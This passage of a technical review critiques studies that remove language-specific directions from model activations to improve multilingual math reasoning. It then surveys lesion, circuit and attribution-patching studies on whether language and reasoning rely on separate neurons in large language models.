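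The gains in English are another reason for caution, because the model has no easier language to switch to on an English problem, and the edit barely moved English activations in the plots. English accuracy on MGSM rose by an average of 1.0 points across the ten models. On XWinograd it rose by 2.3 points, compared with 2.9 for all five languages together. Zhao and colleagues take gains in well-represented languages as evidence that interference affects those languages too. The gains could also come from the search over strengths, or from a mild disturbance that happens to help. The main results compare the edit only with the unedited model, so they don't distinguish between these explanations. Removing random directions, with the same search and the same size of change, would show how much of the gain is related to language.

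The preprint also gives two Russian accuracies for Qwen-2.5-3B without the edit, 60.8% in one table and 71.2% in another. The edited model scores 73.6% in both, so the gain is either 12.8 points or 2.4. The table with the 60.8% score lists an average of 56.36% for that row, but the row's scores average 55.67%. The averages would match if the Russian score were 68.4%, so 60.8% may be a misprint. Most of the other MGSM averages agree with their rows to within 0.2 points, and the discrepancy hardly affects the overall result.

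The second table, which compares the edit with further training, needs more caution. The edit raised the average score of Qwen-2.5-3B from 55.78% to 59.02%, close to the 60.33% reached with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on translated solutions lowered it to 49.09%, but all eleven scores behind that average are multiples of ten, which is extremely unlikely for a test with 250 problems per language. The researchers may have rounded these scores or used a much smaller sample. In the abstract of the published version, Zhao and colleagues repeat the claim that the edit performs as well as or better than further training.

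The two methods also seem to do different things, judging by the results for individual languages. In Bengali, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 35.2% to 53.2%, while the edit reached only 40.8%.

### Stronger edits and later layers

Zhao and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit in three models, from strongly amplifying the language signal to strongly removing it. Accuracy on MGSM tended to rise as they removed more of the signal and fell, most steeply in QwQ-32B, when they amplified it. They conclude that language-specific activation interferes with reasoning.

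The removal half of this curve is more informative than the amplification half. Many large edits damage a model, so lower accuracy under amplification doesn't show that the normal amount of language signal is harmful. For Thai in QwQ-32B, reported accuracy rose by more than 10 points as removal got stronger, while fidelity fell from 0.9 to below 0.4. But the unedited model already solves 89.2% of the Thai problems in the main results, so most of that rise must be recovery from the damage done by amplification.

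Fidelity fell much less in languages such as English and Chinese than in Thai, Bengali and Swahili. According to an appendix, the researchers looked at accuracy with edits in the middle layers and fidelity with edits in the upper layers. The two curves may therefore describe different runs, so the accuracy and fidelity at a given edit strength can't be assumed to describe the same answers.

In the experiment that varied the starting layer, accuracy improved most consistently in the lower and middle layers, where fidelity stayed stable. In the upper layers, fidelity fell in both the intermediate reasoning and the final answer. Tests on four other models gave similar results, and Zhao and colleagues recommend the middle layers as the best compromise.

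The horizontal axis in this experiment gives only the layer where each edit starts, so the results do not measure the effect of single layers. The text does not specify where each edit ends. If it ran to the last layer, an early start would also include all the upper layers, and fidelity should fall at least as much as with a late start. Fidelity stayed stable after early starts, so probably either each edit covered a limited range of layers or the strength was reversed near the output, as in the main experiments. In the first case, the score for layer 10, for example, would reflect a short stretch of layers starting there, and in the second, a combination of removal and amplification over most of the model.

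The drop in fidelity near the output is expected, because an edit there changes word scores almost directly. The gains at lower layers could mean that the model reasons better without the language-specific signal, or that later layers rebuild most of that signal and the remaining difference comes from the choice of ablation strength.

### A second estimate of the subspace

Punglia and colleagues asked how much of the difference between languages a few directions can capture. They used four models with seven to nine billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. They compared Zhao and colleagues' method, which they call MEAN-SVD, with their own method, DIFFPCA.

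MEAN-SVD reduces each language to one average per layer. DIFFPCA instead subtracts each problem's average over all eleven translations, scales each difference to length 1, and finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The scaling prevents a few very large activations from determining the result.

MEAN-SVD and DIFFPCA can give different results. Suppose translation into French moves algebra problems one way along some axis and geometry problems equally far the other way. The average shift is zero, so MEAN-SVD misses the axis, but DIFFPCA finds it because every problem shifts along it. DIFFPCA can also return more than ten directions.

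To measure how well a subspace describes translation, Punglia and colleagues took the difference $v$ between the vectors for the same problem in two languages, and calculated the share of its squared length inside the subspace:

$$\rho_U(v) = \frac{\lVert U^\top v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions of the subspace. If $v$ is (3, 4) and the subspace is the second axis, the share is 16/25, or 64%. Punglia and colleagues call $v$ language-associated variation rather than pure language, because a translation also changes the wording and how the text is split into tokens.

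With ten directions, both methods captured the least of what changed in translation at 51–67% of the model's depth, and captured more towards the output. The pattern was the same on held-out MATH problems and on MGSM. At the lowest point on MGSM, each method captured less than half of the variation (24.0–44.8% for MEAN-SVD and 29.6–46.2% for DIFFPCA). In Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest point was layer 18, which is inside the band where Zhao and colleagues' method suppresses language.

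The share can be low in the middle layers even if they contain a lot of information about language, because it is a ratio that also falls when translation changes more things that vary from problem to problem. Increasing DIFFPCA from 10 to 100 directions at layer 18 raised the share on held-out MATH from 47.9% to 74.0%. The share for 100 random directions was 2.8%.

The more demanding control used the directions of highest variance in all the activations, found without language labels. On MGSM, these captured a larger share than MEAN-SVD in two of the four models, R1-Distill-7B (26.5% against 24.0%) and GLM-Z1-9B (34.6% against 32.8%). DIFFPCA captured more than the control in all four. So the language directions overlap heavily with those that any analysis of the model's main variation would find, and a high share alone doesn't show that a subspace is specific to language.

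### What probes find afterwards

Punglia and colleagues then removed the ten directions completely, at $\lambda = 1$, and tested whether a linear classifier, or probe, could still tell the eleven languages apart. They did this at each layer separately, without running the edited vectors through later layers. They tested two probes on the edited vectors, a frozen probe trained on the original vectors and a retrained probe trained on the edited ones.

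The retrained probes scored above 99.7% at every layer, number of directions and strength tested. In principle, this had to happen at strengths below 1, because a component that has only shrunk can be scaled back up. Zhao and colleagues use only strengths below 1, so no single edit of theirs erases the distinction between languages.

Frozen probes did much worse in three of the four models. The table gives results for ten MEAN-SVD directions at the layer where MEAN-SVD captured the least variation on held-out MATH, with the high-variance directions as a control. Guessing would give about 9%.

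| Model | Layer (depth) | Frozen probe, language directions removed | Frozen probe, high-variance directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 (0.67) | 35.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 (0.60) | 24.3% | 18.6% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 16 (0.59) | 94.6% | 99.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 20 (0.51) | 33.7% | 29.1% |

Removing ten random directions left the frozen probes at 100%. The frozen probes failed most at layer 0 or 1, far below the middle layers where the subspace captured least. A researcher who judged removal by a frozen probe would therefore choose the bottom of the model, even though a newly trained probe can still classify the language there almost perfectly.

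Language survives the complete removal of the ten directions, which seems to conflict with the theorem in *LEACE*. The removal gives every language the same average on the MATH activations used for the fit, so a linear classifier trained on those activations should fail to identify the language.

But Punglia and colleagues fitted the directions on MATH and trained their probes on MGSM. The retrained probes therefore show that the languages differ on MGSM along directions that the MATH averages do not contain. They don't show how well the removal worked on MATH. Training probes on held-out MATH problems, or fitting the directions on part of MGSM, would show how much of the surviving information comes from the change of dataset. The MGSM result is the relevant one for the behavioural experiments, which test the edits on MGSM.

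A mismatch in token position may add to this. In GLM-Z1-9B, the prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's reasoning. Punglia and colleagues compared the vectors just before this marker with those at its end and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.645. They took their directions from the later position and did not test whether the earlier one gives the same results. Editing every prompt token works as intended only if directions from the last token also carry language at all the others.

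### Correct answers in the right language

Punglia and colleagues ran their generation tests only on Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the layer bands of Zhao and colleagues, suppressing at layers 10–19 and amplifying at layers 20–27, and compared 37 versions of the edit. These differed in the method for finding the subspace, the number of directions, the strength, and the removal formula. The three formulas were ordinary projection, one modelled on LEACE, and one that shrank each direction according to how much of its variation came from language. Prompts contained eight worked examples in the language of the problem.

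| Edit on Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Most accurate: ten MEAN-SVD directions, half the reference strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Best joint result: one MEAN-SVD direction, reference strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The unedited model solved 1,727 of 2,750 problems, and all but five of those answers were in the language of the question. With the most accurate edit, it solved 1,808, but 328 of those answers failed the language check. The edit therefore produced 242 fewer correct answers in the language of the question.

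These totals don't prove that the extra 81 correct answers came from switching languages. The edit may have helped on some problems and changed the language on others the model could already solve. To find out, one would have to count how many of the problems the model solved only after the edit were answered in another language.

Switching to English could raise accuracy by letting the model finish solutions that the 512-token limit on answers would otherwise cut off. English text usually needs far fewer tokens than Telugu for the same content, and without any edit, 78.8% of the model's Telugu answers and 36.8% of its Bengali answers reached the limit. Of the 407 combinations of edit and language, 112 changed the share of answers at the limit by more than five percentage points.

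Twelve of the 37 edits raised average accuracy, but only three raised joint accuracy. The best of these used a single direction and the simplest formula, and raised joint accuracy by 1.6 points, or 44 answers. Punglia and colleagues suggest that a narrow edit might change a direction that matters for behaviour while leaving intact the features that keep the output in the right language. They selected and scored this edit on the same 250 problems, a weakness it shares with the gains from tuned strengths, so it needs a test on new problems. After a correction for testing 37 edits, one comparison per measure remained significant, but they do not say which.

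### Changing the language of the prompt

If an edit raises accuracy by moving the model towards English, putting English in the prompt might do the same without editing the activations. Punglia and colleagues tested this by switching the language of the prompt. They kept the problem in its original language but put the eight worked examples and the short cue that introduces the answer in English or Chinese. In a further condition, the problem was also in English. The table shows changes in percentage points for the English versions, averaged over nine languages other than English and Chinese.

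| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy | Accuracy with the problem in English too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.78 | −64.71 | −40.49 | +27.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | +1.87 | −80.44 | −65.24 | +14.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | +1.42 | −72.36 | −53.29 | +20.04 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +1.07 | −22.49 | −6.71 | +32.58 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | +6.53 | −76.76 | −55.73 | +25.91 |

With Chinese examples, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.73 to +3.42 points, and joint accuracy fell in every model.

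The gains from English examples are about as large as those that Zhao and colleagues report for the same models, which range from 0.94 to 2.40 points. So an accuracy gain of this size doesn't require removing language from the activations. But Zhao and colleagues report that fidelity rose slightly in these models, while switching to English examples lowered it by 22 to 80 points. The prompt experiment therefore matches the published results only in accuracy, but it is a good imitation of the most accurate edit in the retest, which also lost fidelity.

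The last column suggests that much of the accuracy is lost in understanding the question. Accuracy rises a little when a Thai problem comes with English examples, and much more when the problem itself is in English. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues also attribute most of the gap between languages to failures of understanding, specifically to a model's inability to translate the input into the language that dominates its reasoning. An edit that helped the model connect a Thai question with the content it shares with English could in theory gain 20 points or more, but the gains so far are much smaller.

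*Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) reports that prompt examples in a mixture of high-resource languages consistently work better than English-only examples, especially for tasks in low-resource languages. Changing the language of the prompt can therefore change accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the language of the answer.

A small change to the prompt can also undo the loss of fidelity. Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples for GLM-Z1-9B and added an instruction to give the explanation and final answer in the language of the problem. This gave 74.62% accuracy and 97.02% fidelity, compared with 70.76% and 94.53% for the original prompt.

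This shows that a model can use English examples and still answer in Thai, but not that combining English examples with the instruction works better than the original prompt. The combination had higher joint accuracy than the original prompt in the first of two runs (72.49% versus 70.44%) but lower in the second (72.04% versus 73.78%). With Chinese examples, the instruction raised joint accuracy from about 18% to between 58% and 60%, still well below the original prompt. The experiment also lacks a condition with the original examples plus the instruction, which would show how much the instruction contributes by itself.

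### What each study can claim

Zhao and colleagues found that, with tuned strengths, moderately editing language directions did not reduce average accuracy on any of their models and often coincided with higher scores. On XWinograd, at least two Qwen models also gave more answers that were both correct and in the right language. This is evidence that the strength of the language signal and accuracy on these tasks are partly independent. The larger claim, that the signal harms reasoning, depends on gains that could partly come from searching for the best strengths.

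Punglia and colleagues show that an edit of this type can raise accuracy and still give users fewer acceptable answers. Their results don't refute the published gains, as they acknowledge. They used one strength schedule for all languages, whereas Zhao and colleagues tuned it for each. The baselines also differed. Unedited Qwen2.5-7B answered in the right language 79.75% of the time in one study and 99.82% in the other, probably in part because the second gave it examples in that language. An edit can hardly improve on 99.82%.

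The retest also adds no evidence about which layers matter for behaviour, because it varied almost every other choice but kept the same two bands of layers as Zhao and colleagues.

### A sweep that could separate the explanations

A more informative experiment would move a band of fixed width through the model, for example layers 0–3, then 4–7, and so on to 24–27 in a 28-layer model. Each run would remove the language directions in one band only, without amplifying them elsewhere. Researchers would refit the directions at each layer, but choose the removal strength once, on separate problems, and use it for every language. They would score accuracy, fidelity and joint accuracy on the same answers, allowing enough tokens for a complete solution in every script.

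The most useful comparisons would be removing random directions that change the activations by the same amount, and repeating the sweep with an instruction to answer every problem in English. If all the answers are in English with and without the edit, any gain in accuracy can't come from switching the answer to English.

| If the gain comes from | Joint accuracy in the original language | Accuracy when all answers must be in English | Random directions |
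|---|---|---|---|
| Less interference with reasoning or understanding | Rises with accuracy | Still rises | Little or no gain |
| A switch to English | Flat or falls where accuracy rises | No gain | Little or no gain |
| A general disturbance or the choice of strength | No consistent pattern on new problems | No consistent pattern | A similar gain |

If removing the subspace from a middle band of layers raised all three scores, and removing random directions did not, that would support Zhao and colleagues. If accuracy rose only in the bands where fidelity fell, and the gain disappeared with answers in English, the switch would be the better explanation. When a model writes out long reasoning before its answer, the language of that reasoning needs a separate score, because the model can reason in English and translate only the last line.

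Such a sweep would need many more problems than MGSM contains. If an edit changes the result on one problem in ten, the standard error of the gain in one language is about 2 points with 250 problems. With about 4,000 problems, it would fall to 0.5 points, which is small enough to make a gain of 1.6 points clearly visible.

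## Whether language and reasoning use the same neurons

Removing what distinguishes Thai from French does not show whether a model can reason without linguistic competence, its command of grammar and word meaning. Researchers test this with a method from neuroscience. They find the units that respond most to language, disable them and check which abilities the model loses, then do the same for reasoning. Some results show clearly separate sets of neurons for language and reasoning, while in others disabling the selected units does no more harm than disabling random ones.

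### From brain scans to language models

Brain areas in the human language network respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words, and they respond little to arithmetic or music. For causal evidence, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of patients with damage only in these areas. These patients have severe problems with language but can mostly still calculate, reason and work out what other people believe. Other networks support those abilities. The multiple demand network becomes more active as tasks of many kinds get harder, and the theory-of-mind network is active when someone thinks about other people's beliefs.

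In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) mention neuroscientists who think this account relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who question the separation of language from its uses.

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the sentence contrast to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and scored every unit with the t statistic described earlier. A unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector has 131,072 units. They ranked the units from all layers together and set the highest-scoring ones to zero.

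In ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, this severely damaged the models' language. With 1% of its units zeroed this way, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", whereas with a random 1% zeroed, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog. Zeroing as little as 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

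The same approach worked less well for reasoning. To find units for mathematics, the researchers contrasted hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. For social reasoning, they contrasted stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Disabling the top 1% of units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for social reasoning.

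The experiment also can't show that reasoning survives without language, as it does in many patients, who can solve problems in symbols or pictures. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand the question, so it fails every task posed in words.

### Outlier units and unexpected controls

Hanna and colleagues argue that these lesions could break a model even if it had no language network. A few units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and earlier research found that storing them less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If one of these units averages 62 on sentences and 60 on non-words, the two conditions differ by only 2, but zeroing the unit during a sentence changes its activation by an average of 62. Random lesions are a poor control for this because a lesion of a random 1% of the model has only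 a 1% chance of including any particular unit.

The objection is stronger against zeroing the units than against the way AlKhamissi and colleagues selected them. They ranked units by a t statistic, which divides the difference between a unit's responses to sentences and to non-words by the uncertainty in that difference. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would not change its t value. Hanna and colleagues expect the contrast to pick outliers because of their size, but an outlier would rank highly only if its responses to sentences and non-words differed reliably.

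A study of grammar supports this. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models for the units that respond most to errors in each of 67 grammatical phenomena. They selected units twice for each phenomenon, using different sentences each time, and between 63% and 95% of the units were the same. They then took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. If the method simply picked units with large activations, the overlap should have stayed high, but it fell to 1%, about the level of chance. Lesioning the selected units also did more harm than lesioning random units when the researchers replaced activations with their mean instead of zero.

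The reasoning results have replicated less well. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest scores, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%. Across three theory-of-mind and three mathematics benchmarks, zeroing the highest-scoring units did not do significantly more damage than zeroing the controls.

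Two results were the opposite of those expected. On the MATH benchmark, ablating the lowest-scoring units reduced performance the most. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units selected for mathematics reduced performance more than ablating those selected for theory of mind.

The first surprise is partly due to the choice of control. The lowest-scoring units, which Jamaa and colleagues describe as the least involved in the task, have large negative t values. They respond more to easy arithmetic than to hard arithmetic, and they may well matter for mathematics. An uninvolved unit would have a t value near zero. The comparison with random units doesn't have this flaw, so it is stronger evidence against the method.

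The stimuli may explain why the method failed. The hard problems used numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones numbers from 1 to 20, so the selected units may respond to large numbers rather than to difficulty. The theory-of-mind contrast had only ten stories of each kind. The method selects the top 1% of units even if none responds to the contrast, and with so few stories, much of that 1% could be noise.

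### How much to remove, and from which layers

Whether a lesion looks specific can depend on its size. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentences for each phenomenon to select units, zeroed those units, and tested the model's preference for grammatical sentences on the other half. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Units zeroed | Most responsive units | Random units | Ratio |
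|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 1.2 |

A lesion of 5% does the most damage but provides the least evidence about grammar, because lesioning random units does almost as much damage. One likely reason is that damage accumulates along the residual stream. In a 32-layer model, if a lesion zeroes a random 0.5% of the coordinates after each layer, a given coordinate has an 85% chance of never being zeroed. With 1% the chance is 72%, and with 5% it is only 19%, so most of what the early layers wrote would be lost before the end.

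The averages also combine models with very different results. At 1%, the loss was 20.9 points in a Gemma model and 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model.

Ranking units across the whole model can concentrate a lesion in a few layers, which complicates the comparison with a random control. Suppose a lesion of 1,311 units, 400 of them in one middle layer, does more harm than removing 1,311 units drawn at random from the whole model. The extra harm may come from the role of the selected units, or from losing any 400 units in that layer. To distinguish these explanations, the random control needs to remove the same number of units from each layer as the lesion does.

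Taking 1% of units from every layer, or about 41 per layer in a 32-layer Llama model, avoids this problem but creates another. The lesion removes the 41 highest-scoring units in each layer, even if none are specific to language. In the first layers, where most damage affects everything that follows, a lesion of "language units" could therefore harm reasoning as well.

Ranking units across the whole model can count the same coordinate many times, because the residual stream carries values forward. A coordinate that responds to sentences after layer 12 will often do so after layers 13 and 14 too. A list of 1,311 units might therefore contain only 100 different coordinates, each at about 13 layers. Zeroing them would be more like deleting a small subspace over a band of layers than removing 1,311 separate units, so randomly chosen units would not be a matched control.

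### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits to avoid the problems with lesions. A lesion shows that certain units are necessary, but it can miss others that contribute. A circuit is a small part of the network that can still do a task when every activation outside it comes from a different input, so it should contain nearly everything the model needs for that task.

They divided tasks into two groups, following Mahowald and colleagues (2024). Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as writing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". Functional competence means using language to do something else, such as naming the capital of France or keeping track of which object is in which box. They studied five tasks of each kind in five models with two to eight billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least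 85% of the model's performance.

If two circuits have $n_1$ and $n_2$ connections and share $s$ of them, their overlap is

$$\frac{s}{n_1 + n_2 - s}.$$

They also ran each circuit on the other tasks. If $m$ is the full model's score on a task, $m_{\emptyset}$ its score when all activations come from the different input, and $m_C$ the circuit's score, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\emptyset}}{m - m_{\emptyset}}.$$

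A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.11 on another task recovers 11% of the performance that was lost.

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Formal and functional tasks mostly use different connections, but so do any two formal tasks. This seems unlike the human language network, which responds to both grammar and word meaning. The two groups separate better when tasks are compared by faithfulness, or how well the circuit for one task performs another. Grouping the tasks this way put all the formal tasks together. But even within a group, a typical circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another task.

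The connections shared between circuits ran through the whole depth of the model, so the overlap is not just a shared first stage for reading the text. Nearly all of these connections were between MLPs, and every circuit included the MLP in every layer. Two tasks without natural language, symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token, also had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks, so posing the functional tasks in words does not explain the overlap.

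### Forty-six tasks in larger models

The clearest evidence that language and reasoning use separate neurons comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =".

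Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the right answer. For each task they kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. These counts are 0.1% of all the MLP neurons in the smallest and largest models, so the researchers appear to have ranked the neurons from all layers together.

They then tested the neurons from one task on another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced these neurons' activations with the values from the other version of the same prompt. The table shows the average overlap between tasks, calculated with the formula above, and the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

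| Domain of the selected neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (8 tasks) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

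The separation between language and the other domains holds in both directions. Replacing language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than half a point, and replacing the neurons of other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4 points. In people, a two-way result like this is the standard evidence that two abilities are separate. The pattern appeared in all six models, although for social reasoning the difference in accuracy losses was not statistically significant.

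Tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict, but even two tasks from the same domain share less than half of their selected neurons. The 12.9% overlap within a domain means that two tasks share about 23% of their selected neurons, and the 3.0% overlap across domains means that they share about 6%. Random selection would give 0.1%.

The overall averages also mostly reflect formal reasoning. That domain has 20 of the 46 tasks but accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within domains, and nine of its tasks are arithmetic. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

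Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which could make them activate the same neurons. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by shared neurons and, separately, by the similarity of their prompts. The neuron grouping matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while the prompt grouping scored at most 0.39. In the small GPT-2 model, which fails the reasoning tasks, the neuron grouping separated only language from everything else.

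These are useful checks, but GPT-2 also differs from the main models in size and training. The prompt comparisons used separate text encoders and the model's input vectors, not its middle-layer activations, which represent meaning in context. Seven of the nine physical tasks share one prompt template, which may account for some of their overlap.

### What the replacement can miss

The replacement values limit what Han and colleagues' main experiment can show about language. On an arithmetic problem, the two versions of the prompt have the same grammar and differ only in a number. Neurons that process grammar should therefore have nearly the same activations in both, so exchanging those activations changes almost nothing. The model would still be able to do the arithmetic after the exchange, even if it needed its grammar neurons to understand the problem.

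Zero and mean replacement do not have this weakness, and Han and colleagues tried both on Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on the other domains. With mean replacement, the losses were 6.2 and 0.6 points. Both methods still reduced accuracy much more on language tasks than on the other domains, but the language losses were less than half the 19.6 points lost with the main method in this model. The remaining neurons may be enough for the model to understand the prompts.

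The choice of language tasks also matters. Five of Han and colleagues' eight tasks test agreement, such as matching "this" or "these" to the noun that follows. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement is unusual among grammatical phenomena. Each type of agreement shared 15% to 23% of its units with other types of agreement, but only 6% to 8% with the rest of grammar. No unit in any model was among the most responsive for all 67 phenomena. Han and colleagues may therefore have found neurons for agreement, but it is less clear that these belong to one system for all of language.

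In another test, the team zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a domain and asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days differs from an identical one at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. We would expect this if the mechanisms were separate, and the model had to understand the question in both cases, but this is a single example.

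### Same layers, different neurons

In the models Han and colleagues studied, the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. Two tasks can therefore depend on almost all the same layers while sharing very few neurons. Suppose a grammar task and an arithmetic task each depend on 100 neurons in layer 25 and share six of them. Skipping the layer would damage both tasks, but removing only the 94 neurons specific to grammar could leave arithmetic intact.

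Deleting a direction from the residual stream raises a similar problem to skipping a layer, because the direction can combine the outputs of many neurons with different functions.

Only language neurons appear in substantial numbers in early layers as well as later ones. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers analyse the sentence and that reasoning neurons in later layers work on the result. This is plausible and fits the finding that damaging the first layers harms nearly everything the model does.

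But the way they measured neurons could produce part of this pattern. They scored each neuron only at the last token of the prompt, and the score depends on how much the neuron's activation differs between the two versions. "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =" end in the same token, so a neuron at that position can respond to the changed number only after attention has carried information about it there. In one of the language examples, one version ends in "these" and the other in "this", so the activations can differ from the first layer onwards.

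Early-layer neurons that process numbers at the numbers' own token positions would get no score. The absence of arithmetic neurons from early layers may therefore only show that arithmetic information has not yet reached the end of the prompt. Scoring neurons at every token position would test this.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result.

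| Study | Unit | Basis for selection | Replacement | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Coordinate of the residual stream | Response to sentences or harder tasks | Zero | Up to 13 billion |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Coordinate of the residual stream | Response to harder arithmetic or false beliefs | Zero | 3–90 billion |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Coordinate of the residual stream | Response to grammatical errors | Zero or mean | 1.5–7 billion |
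| Hanna and colleagues | Mainly connections between attention heads and MLPs | Estimated effect on the answer | Value from another input | 2–8 billion |
| Han and colleagues | Neuron inside an MLP | Estimated effect on the answer | Value from another input, zero or mean | 24–123 billion |

Model size is unlikely to explain why Han and colleagues found separate reasoning neurons and Jamaa and colleagues did not. Both studies tested Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The separation also doesn't increase steadily with size across the six models that Han and colleagues tested. Overlap within domains was 5.9 times the overlap across domains in a 32-billion-parameter model, but 4.3 times in the largest model.

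How the units were selected is a better explanation. A unit can be very active during hard arithmetic without influencing the answer, just as a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Attribution patching selects neurons by their estimated influence on the answer, so lesioning them is more likely to change it. The type of unit probably matters too. A coordinate of the residual stream contains the sum of what all earlier layers wrote there, while an MLP neuron belongs to one layer and may have a narrower function.

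Much of the difference between Han and colleagues' results and Hanna and colleagues' results probably comes from their thresholds. Han and colleagues select the most influential 0.1% of neurons. Hanna and colleagues include enough units in a circuit to preserve 85% of performance, which takes around a quarter of the model when the units are neurons. When Han and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.05% to 5%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains fell from 5.4 to 1.4. The most influential neurons may be specialized while most of the supporting ones are shared. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks were also more varied, which would lower the overlap between them.

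The studies also define "language" differently. Comparing sentences with non-words selects neurons that respond to meaningful text, including many that a model needs to process a question. Comparing "this" with "these" cancels out what the two prompts share and selects neurons for one grammatical choice. The results would therefore not conflict if removing the first set broke reasoning and removing the second left it intact.

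A direct test could take a model that both studies used, such as Qwen2.5-32B, and apply each study's method to select MLP neurons for the same tasks. The lesions would need to include the same number of neurons in each layer, and the random controls would need to match them in layer and typical activation. Repeating the lesions separately in early, middle and late layers would show whether reasoning depends on language neurons at one stage but not at another.

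The tasks should also include problems whose answer depends on grammar. For example, a model could be told that a farmer with nine sheep sells "the sheep that was sick" and asked whether eight are left. The answer is yes, but changing "was" to "were" makes it no. Researchers could copy only the activations of the agreement neurons from the "were" version into the "was" version. If the answer changed to no, the model's reasoning would depend on information from those neurons, even if arithmetic uses a different set. If the answer stayed the same while those neurons still controlled the choice between "was" and "were" in ordinary sentences, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.
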